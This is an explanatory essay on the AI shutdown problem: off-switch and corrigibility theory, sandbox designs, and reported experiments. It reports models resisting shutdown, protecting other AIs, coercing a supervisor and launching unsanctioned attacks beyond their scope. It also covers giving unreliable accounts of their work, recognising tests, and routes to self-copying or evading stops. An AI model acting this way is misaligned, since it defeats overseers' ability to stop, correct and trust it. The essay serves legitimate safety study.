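In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the set-up of the game but denies that it guarantees deference. He argues first that an agent may not value learning. The case for deferring resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly on new evidence. But some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one can rationally refuse free information because it might be misleading. Correct updating also takes so much computation that real systems can at best approximate it, and an agent that knows this about itself cannot be certain that new evidence will improve its decisions.

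Neth also objects that the agent may not learn what people prefer. In an example adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

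Neth points out that Rob could listen to Alice without deferring to her. When Rob is confident enough, Alice's refusal doesn't change his mind, so he can hear her say no and book the hotel anyway. The right-hand case in the table works the same way. When a human who errs 5% of the time says no, the agent should conclude that there is an 84% probability that the action is good. Going ahead then has an expected value of about 5, while obeying is worth 0.

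An agent that resists being switched off will sometimes be right to do so. An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that an agent which knows people make mistakes shouldn't always defer to them. Neth agrees that ignoring a person can look reasonable if the agent's starting beliefs are reasonable. But designers made agents uncertain about what people want because they couldn't write it down exactly, and giving an agent the right starting beliefs about it is presumably just as hard. A commenter on the online post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues more practically that it is worth losing some value by stopping systems that were right to carry on, if this lets people stop one that is confidently destroying the world.

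Neth shows that deference is not guaranteed, though he allows that such agents might still defer most of the time. But people need an off switch most when a system is confident and wrong, and in the off-switch game a confident system has the least incentive to accept one.

### Corrigibility

Another approach is to build acceptance of shutdown into the system directly. In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors called the property they wanted *corrigibility*. Under their criteria, as Thorstad lists them, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, it tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

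The simplest method would be to penalize the agent for tampering with its switch, but a penalty of 1,000 won't deter an agent that expects to gain 2,000 by staying on. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon conclude in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that the difference in value "should be infinitely larger" than anything at stake in the task (quoted in *The Law of Stop*, 2026). But an agent with a literally infinite aversion to tampering would give up any amount of useful work to make tampering even slightly less likely.

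Soares and co-authors instead adjust the agent's goal so that shutdown makes no difference to how well it scores. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach achieves is an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. If the cable to the switch were in the way of a repair, it would cut the cable. Indifference therefore meets the definition's requirement that the agent tolerate shutdown, but not its requirement that the agent maintain the switch.

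Training can also teach a system to resist. A learner that people keep interrupting may learn to disable its off switch if doing so earns more reward. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods avoid this. If there are limits on how often interruptions happen, these methods learn the same behaviour as they would without interruptions. This doesn't guarantee that the system will learn to let people switch it off.

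### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that the difficulty is general. The agent he considers can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent people from pressing it, or press it itself. In Thorstad's account of the result, Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, most of them familiar principles of consistent choice. It follows that the agent will reliably prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

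Thorstad replies that nobody in this model has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences will not treat ignoring a request as the same as never receiving one. This is a good answer for agents that trust the person making the request, but an agent confident that the person is mistaken is still in the situation Neth describes.

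Thornley's remedy is to build agents with *incomplete preferences*. An agent has incomplete preferences if it cannot rank some outcomes, even as equally good. Many people cannot rank two very different careers, for example, and a small pay rise in one of them doesn't change that.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why a useful agent that doesn't interfere with its shutdown button must have gaps of this kind in its preferences. Suppose an agent runs a shop. It should be willing to work to earn £110 instead of £100 while the button is unpressed. It should not spend anything to move between "unpressed, £100" and "pressed", or between "unpressed, £110" and "pressed". If it considered the outcomes in each of those pairs equally good, it would have to consider £100 and £110 equally good too, and would have no reason to earn the extra £10. So the agent cannot score every outcome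 on a single scale.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. He adds a principle he calls Timestep Dominance. Roughly, the agent compares two options separately for each time at which it might shut down, and rejects an option that is never better than the other and sometimes worse.

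Suppose an agent earns 1 in its first period and 10 in its second if it is still running. If it leaves the button alone, it has a 50% chance of reaching the second period. Blocking the button uses up the first period's earnings but raises that chance to 90%. An agent that maximises its expected total will block the button, because 0.9 × 10 = 9 is more than 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. Thornley's agent instead compares the two options separately for each possible shutdown time. If it shuts down after one period, leaving the button gives it 1 and blocking gives it 0. If it shuts down after two, leaving gives 11 and blocking gives 10. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone. Thornley expects the principle to rule out resistance more generally, because resisting shutdown takes time and resources that the agent could have spent on its task.

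The post raises the worry that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. Suppose the shop agent can make commitments in advance. It arranges for someone to press the button in some of the cases where it would have earned £100, and in an equal number of cases it prevents a press and earns £110. The overall probability of a press stays the same, so the agent has made no trade that its preferences forbid. It also earns more on average when the button is unpressed, which it prefers. But the agent is now causing presses that people didn't want and blocking presses that they needed.

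In the comments on the post, Thornley replies that this process can only fill gaps in an agent's preferences, not reverse existing ones, and that an agent that follows Timestep Dominance already prefers not resisting to resisting. He says this thinking is new and he is not yet confident in it. The post's author is also reasonably optimistic, but warns that choosing a different decision rule does not automatically remove the problem.

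Making an agent neutral about how long it runs can also reduce its performance. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on simple grid games to be neutral about how long a game lasts, and by their own measures the agents did almost as well as possible. Thorstad examines a game that ends after two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both of the coins on the board. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long game offers. Similarly, a neutral agent in charge of a long project would see no reason to renew the lease on its own server. *Corrigibility Transformation* also argues that Thornley's method falls short of full corrigibility, because his agent plans for a long history as though it were certain to happen, even when it has only a tiny chance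 of surviving a shutdown command.

### Systems that seek their own shutdown

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, examined the idea of making shutdown an AI system's main goal and useful work its second at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Others, including the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, had already proposed versions of it. A weak system would do the work because it couldn't reach the off switch, while a dangerously capable one would reach the switch and turn itself off.

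Conitzer puts the system inside two nested sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can affect. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, and a system that escapes from it finds a simple shutdown button. The designers set up the inner sandbox so that every worrying ability offers a quick way out. To guard against unrestricted web access, for instance, they could create a public web page that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the system about it. A system that gained this access would visit the page and shut itself down before doing anything else.

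The instrumental argument then works in people's favour, but it can also work against them. A system that wants to be off might do great damage to make sure it stays off, or build other AI systems to help. It might also wait and prepare for its shutdown in ways nobody would like. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way the design could fail. If training leads an agent to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake, it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

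Conitzer sketches a proof that the design would prevent dangerous systems, and acknowledges that the proof assumes a lot. The designers must anticipate every dangerous ability and give each one an easier route to the button. Capabilities must grow gradually enough that people test a system able to escape the inner sandbox before they build a dangerous one. That system must press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger systems.

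The last assumption may be the hardest to meet. Conitzer worries that developers would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again until the safeguard became meaningless. In July 2026, OpenAI quickly resumed hacking tests once it had repaired the weaknesses it knew of, which suggests that the worry is realistic. The design could still be worth adding to other safeguards, because it needs only one dangerous ability to trigger the shutdown in time.

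### Language models and goals

All of these arguments are about agents that compare outcomes and choose the best. Today's AI agents run on language models, and it's not clear that this description fits them. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of network behind these models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. Conitzer similarly points out that a user's goal is only one of the things that shape a language model's output, alongside its training and any higher-level instructions.

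If language models do not pursue goals in this way, Omohundro's argument gives less reason to expect resistance, but the proposed remedies also have less support. The proof that an uncertain agent will defer assumes that the agent maximises expected value. Thornley's proposal relies on what he calls a hypothesis, that features which go together in human preferences will also go together in artificial agents. For example, people who have no preference between two things are usually unwilling to pay to swap one for the other. A trained model might lack the preference but still be willing to pay.

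A system can also fail to stop without pursuing any goal of its own. Conitzer gives the example of a model whose earlier training or instructions require it to complete every objective. It might delay a shutdown that it was supposed to carry out at once, because it still had work to finish. Language models can also behave for a while as if they had goals without maximising anything. METR found that the July agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test scored its answers, which fits that description but is not evidence that they would have resisted a shutdown. Researchers can partly test whether a given model would resist by giving it a task, telling it that they are about to stop it, and recording what it does.

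## Whether today's models accept being stopped

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people can keep control of AI, published the best-known experiment on whether AI models resist being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later extended it to thirteen language models. Thorstad calls the 2026 version of their paper the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far.

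A model that interferes with its own shutdown may only be trying to finish its task, in which case clearer instructions could be enough to stop the interference. Or it may have a stable preference for continuing to run, which would persist even when it had no task left and people had plainly told it to stop. Such a preference would probably call for changes in training. Neither case would show that the model could defeat a determined operator, who can also cut its power or revoke its access.

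### Palisade's maths problems

Palisade's researchers asked each model to solve a series of maths problems, which it had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message told the model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. If the model still managed to answer later problems, the researchers counted this as resistance. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

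In those runs, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when instructed to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over any other instruction.

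Thorstad draws limited conclusions from these results because the experiment used only one task, no model could have done significant harm in it, and the problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen. But this last point applies only to the runs with an explicit instruction, which operators will not always remember to include. Without it, all three of the most capable models resisted about nine times in ten.

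Even a 2% rate matters at scale, because an operator who stopped a thousand sessions would meet resistance in about 20. However, Palisade tested a shutdown script that the model could interfere with. Cutting power to the computers running the model would have worked regardless.

### Conflicting instructions

In 2025, researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed that the models were confused about their priorities. The models had to finish the maths problems and allow a shutdown, but they could not do both, and nobody had made clear which mattered more.

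The team tested this by building a similar environment for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers warned the model about the shutdown and told it to comply, it complied immediately in 84% of runs. When they then told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it did so in all 1,000 runs. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini. Thorstad notes that the models still complied when told that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system.

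In another version, the request to shut down came only after the model had submitted its answers, so complying no longer conflicted with the task. All three models complied every time, even without the clearer wording. This is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for continuing to run, because a model with that preference would have had a reason to resist even after finishing its work.

Ambiguity fits the high rates of resistance in Palisade's original runs and the sharp fall for GPT-5 and o3 once the prompt mentioned shutdown. It fits Grok 4's results less well. That model, which the DeepMind team did not test, still resisted in two thirds of runs after Palisade addressed the conflict directly. Ambiguity by itself also can't explain why GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and Grok 4 in 72% when both received the same instruction. The models must have resolved the conflict differently, presumably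 because of their training.

Palisade replied that removing the ambiguity lowered resistance but "often does not eliminate it, even when the prompt is quite stringent", according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. The DeepMind team acknowledged that its own wording might fail in a different environment. A perfect record over 1,000 runs does not rule out rare failures, because if the true rate of resistance were 0.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

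The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. A Palisade researcher has agreed that the resistance comes substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks, and not from a general motive to survive. But Russell's coffee machine doesn't need a motive to survive either, and a model that stays on to finish its maths problems may be following the same reasoning. The DeepMind results show that a clearly worded instruction could override that reasoning for these models in this setting. Such an instruction is useful if operators foresee the conflict and can write it in time.

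### A preference for keeping models running

The models' behavior in other experiments is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would allow people to shut down other AI systems. The seven models they tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3, according to Toback's *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That*. In one scenario, a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have ended another AI system.

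Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with another model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interactions. In separate tests, a Google DeepMind team had found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. The team added that companies almost never stress this in their real prompts. But the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song told Fortune that her team's prompts had not stressed it either.

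In the server scenario, the task was to carry out the shutdown, so a drive to complete tasks should have made the model comply. Its interference suggests that something else affected its behaviour. It might have had a preference about the survival of AI systems, or it might have been continuing a story in which it had a friend to protect. The second explanation is plausible because the 99.7% figure applies to a model with a friendly history in an invented setting. A model that protects another also might not protect itself.

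Thorstad also discusses a widely reported experiment from 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude 4 took coercive action against a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. This shows that a model can behave this way without being told to resist, but one case cannot show that a preference is stable. To show that, the same model would have to resist across unrelated tasks, after finishing its work, and despite clear instructions not to. The DeepMind team found evidence against the last two in the models it tested. Those models date from 2025, and more capable successors may behave differently.

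### Agents that exceed their limits

A shutdown request is one of many limits that people place on an agent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents had exceeded other limits after it asked them to find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

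| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These shares are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents reused material it left behind, so the runs were not independent. Only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs was affected, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 15%.

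The test conditions also made unsanctioned actions more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not specify how the agents could use the internet, according to OpenAI. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules.

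Agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty prompt doesn't explain everything. AISI believes the agents did this to complete the task. It has not established when they understood that their actions were real. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

On 28 September, AISI published another evaluation, this time entirely inside a simulation, with the cyber classifiers again off. It measured how often OpenAI's models carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

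AISI then clarified the instructions, limiting the agents to a specific list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated target outside that list, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of its behaviour, though they may explain some of it.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. But companies that want agents to work without interruption have a reason to automate such replies. Asking for permission is a much weaker safeguard if the agent treats a vague reply as consent.

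OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI figures in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

Both sets of results could be accurate. AISI's headline figures count completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as willingness to exceed the limits, and a less capable model could try as often but fail more. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity of other kinds from GPT-6 Astra. The safer conclusion is that a score of 0% in one environment doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another.

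According to AISI, the main limitation of its result is that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might take more liberties if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or fewer if it thinks somebody is assessing it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found a related problem in the next version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On the day of AISI's publication, the company said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

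GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at completing difficult tasks and less inclined to give up early, but it could carry on without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it overcome obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The same difficulty could arise with shutdown, because an instruction to stop mid-task is also an obstacle to finishing the task. Training that rewards persistence might therefore weaken compliance with shutdown unless developers also train and test for it.

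The decision to shelve the model is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release over this kind of failure. It did not halt the model line for long, as OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety documentation for the successor, 50 days later, on 17 November. According to passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes reassuring results harder to trust, since a model that recognises a shutdown test may comply there and resist elsewhere.

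### Defeating a determined operator

None of these experiments tested whether a model could keep running while people used every means they had to stop it. Some of the skills it would need are improving quickly. In a later AISI evaluation, agents tried to take over a small simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

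A configuration error gave the agents more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also points out that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace any security team monitoring the network and responding. An operator trying to stop an agent has further advantages, such as control over the computers it runs on. The results therefore show that the newer models can break into a simulated network, but give little indication of how they would fare against an operator trying to shut them down.

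The July incident offers a little evidence about a real stop. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. No agent had tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. Staff knew which machines the agents were on and controlled all of them, so they did not need the agents' cooperation.

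## What an off switch can reach

Stopping a system is harder than it was for AISI if copies are running on other people's computers or nobody knows where they are. People can stop a system at several points, from a single session to the chips it runs on, and each kind of stop leaves something different running.

### From one session to the chips

| Where the stop acts | Who can operate it | What stops | What can keep running |
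|---|---|---|---|
| A session | The user, deployer or developer | One run of the agent | Other sessions, and programs the agent has installed elsewhere |
| Credentials | Whoever issued the passwords, keys or tokens | Access to the services they open | The agent itself, and any access that nobody knows about |
| A customer account | The developer or cloud provider | Every agent under that account | The same model for all other customers |
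| The model's servers | The developer, or the company that rents it computers | Every copy on those servers | Copies elsewhere |
| A data centre | Its operator, or the electricity utility | Everything in the building | Other sites, and the building itself if it has backup power |
| The chips | Today, whoever has the machines; under some proposals, a licensing authority | Any model on those chips | Chips that don't need a licence |

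None of these stops undoes what an agent has already done. A message stays in its recipient's inbox, and a program that the agent installed on someone else's computer can keep running after the session ends. If that program gets its instructions from a hosted model, it stops receiving them when the developer shuts down the model's servers. If its instructions are fixed, it keeps following them until somebody finds and removes it. In July, OpenAI could end its agents' runs, but only Hugging Face could clean up the servers where they had run code.

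*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of escalating responses and explains why each might fail. Revoking credentials works only if people know which ones the agent holds, and agents have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. Cutting the electricity may also fail, because a utility controls only the supply from the grid. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. A data centre's operator can shut off the backup supply as well, so a power cut works much better with the operator's help.

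Cutting a building off from the internet without that help is no simpler, because every company that provides a connection must be reached, and one missed path may be enough to keep it online. The right building can also be hard to find. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

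These stops may also fail together. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring they rely on, and interfere with the computers that would carry out the order.

### Hosted models

An off switch reaches furthest when only the developer uses a hosted model. One company then issues the credentials, controls the servers and employs the people who would stop the system. The company still needs an accurate list of what is running. OpenAI had this control in July but at first overlooked one version of its model.

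Suppose a hosted model runs agents inside thousands of companies. Each agent works on its company's systems with its company's credentials, but depends on the developer's servers to decide what to do next. The developer can stop all the agents at once, but this would seriously disrupt customers whose agents are working properly. To stop only the faulty agents, it has to know which ones are faulty. It can see the requests that reach its servers, but it may not know what an agent has changed on a customer's systems or which credentials the agent holds there.

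The customers know more about their own systems, but many are not ready to act. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals in 2026 and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to stop a running agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. A company's survey is weak evidence about businesses in general, but even if the true figure were half as high, a developer with 5,000 business customers would have about 2,000 without a tested way to stop a running agent in real time.

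Preparing for a shutdown can also make it less effective. A security executive quoted by ITPro advises businesses to have alternative models ready, so that losing one doesn't halt their work. This is sensible if the first model is the problem. But if an agent misbehaves because of its instructions or tampered data, switching models automatically would let it carry on with the same permissions.

Some closed models also run where their developer can't turn them off. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates extra credentials for itself and sends the firm false logs. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but the developer can't stop the agent because somebody else controls the computers.

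### Open-weight models

An open-weight model has no central off switch once people have downloaded it, because they can run it without anyone else's cooperation. They can also run it without sending anything to the developer, who may not know who has a copy. Removing the file from a download page prevents new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies.

A developer could publish the weights with a program that checks for permission before each run. But the weights are only numbers, and anyone who has them can run them with other software that lacks this check. Other safeguards have the same weakness. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) warns that people can remove an open model's safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

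Many local switches remain. Each user can stop their own copy, and a cloud company can stop any copies it finds on its machines. If 10,000 copies were running and people stopped 99% of them, this would greatly reduce a harm that grows with the number of copies, such as fraud. But 100 copies would be left, and any of them could be copied again. Stopping 99% might achieve little against a system that could spread by itself or do great harm from one machine.

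The lack of a central switch also makes open models more useful. AISI notes that users can depend on them because no provider can change or withdraw them, and that users can run them without sending data to the provider. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If that model had had a central switch, whoever controlled it could have taken this defence away.

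### How long hosting contains a capability

Open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed ones, so developers can still turn off the most capable systems. Doing so contains a particular capability only until open-weight models have it too.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on an index that combines many capability tests. AISI found a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. It did worse on longer simulated attacks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic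 had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because there were fewer simulations than short tasks.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The two organisations used different tests, so the gap may not have widened since July.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's four months would become nearly eight. But AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Stealing a closed model's weights would remove the lag altogether.

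When the best models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. It outperformed GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

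Together, these estimates suggest that controlling hosted models alone would contain a given capability for roughly four to eight months after its release. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability so far, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would reach similar ability between August and November. Those dates are only a rough guide, because AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps.

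Defenders can use the delay to fix weaknesses, but they also have to get the fixes to users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The delay helps less if a capability remains dangerous however well people prepare. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and AISI says the estimate supports no conclusions about other capabilities.

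Other off switches become less effective over time. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the best models within a year. If that still holds, a capability that now needs a data centre could run on home computers within a year, and closing data centres would no longer stop it.

### Self-copying

A hosted model could also end up outside its developer's control by copying itself. It would have to obtain its own weights, find computers to run on, install itself there and keep its access. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for simplified versions of these steps, such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of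 the time.

AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in copying themselves across the internet in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there. AISI had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to. These results are from 2025, and more capable models have since appeared.

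A system that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks may complete a sequence of them much less often. If it had an independent 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If its chance were 80% at three steps and 10% at the last, it would complete all four about 5% of the time.

But a system might be able to try again. With a 13% chance each time, ten independent attempts would give it about a 75% chance of escaping at least once. Low success rates are therefore reassuring mainly if a failed attempt raises an alarm and somebody responds.

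An agent running on an open-weight model can re-establish itself more easily because it can download its own weights, as anyone can. It still needs suitable computers, and its model is probably some months behind the best ones. Colgan and colleagues accept that if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, the shutdown is unlikely to work.

### Chips that need a licence

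Every copy of a model needs hardware, so a switch in the chips could in principle stop copies whose owners refuse to cooperate. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". Withholding the licence would cut off a system's computing power, whoever had its weights. Versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

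The speed of such a switch would depend on how long each licence lasted. If licences lasted 30 days and expired at evenly spread times, chips would run for an average of 15 days after the authority stopped renewing licences, and some for the full 30. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. One-day licences would stop chips much sooner, but a fault at the licensing authority could then halt legitimate work around the world within a day. An attacker who took control of the authority could do the same deliberately, or keep licensing the chips that people wanted to stop.

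The scheme also has to cover enough chips. It would not stop chips already in use without the mechanism, and a system could move to chips from a country that hadn't joined. CNAS therefore suggests that the countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate to ensure all such chips have the mechanism built in.

U.S. legislation has not gone this far. The closest measure, the Chip Security Act, is meant to prevent the smuggling of advanced chips to China and would apply to chips sent abroad. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several ways to check a chip's location, including inspections, certification by American companies and "ping-based" verification, in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server.

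The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replied that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur could not be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. Measuring reply times would help officials find chips, but it would not let them turn the chips off.

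According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version of the bill calls for a study of ways to prevent tampering and to verify what work a chip is doing, after which the government could require additional mechanisms. The House committee's version gives officials up to a year to require the location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the House version makes inspections optional and doesn't require them to be unannounced. An owner who expects an inspection can move the chips first.

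Manufacturers first objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a chipmaker in the association, privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. It has since announced it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

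*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that some industry groups have also worried that the bill would hurt American sales abroad, though companies that support it reject this. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks would protect privacy and let American companies export more, because officials could approve sales without fearing that the chips would end up elsewhere. That reply is less convincing for operating licences, because a foreign buyer might accept a chip that reveals its location but refuse one that another government could turn off.

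A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, though it has passed one every year for the last half century.

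### RAND's assessments

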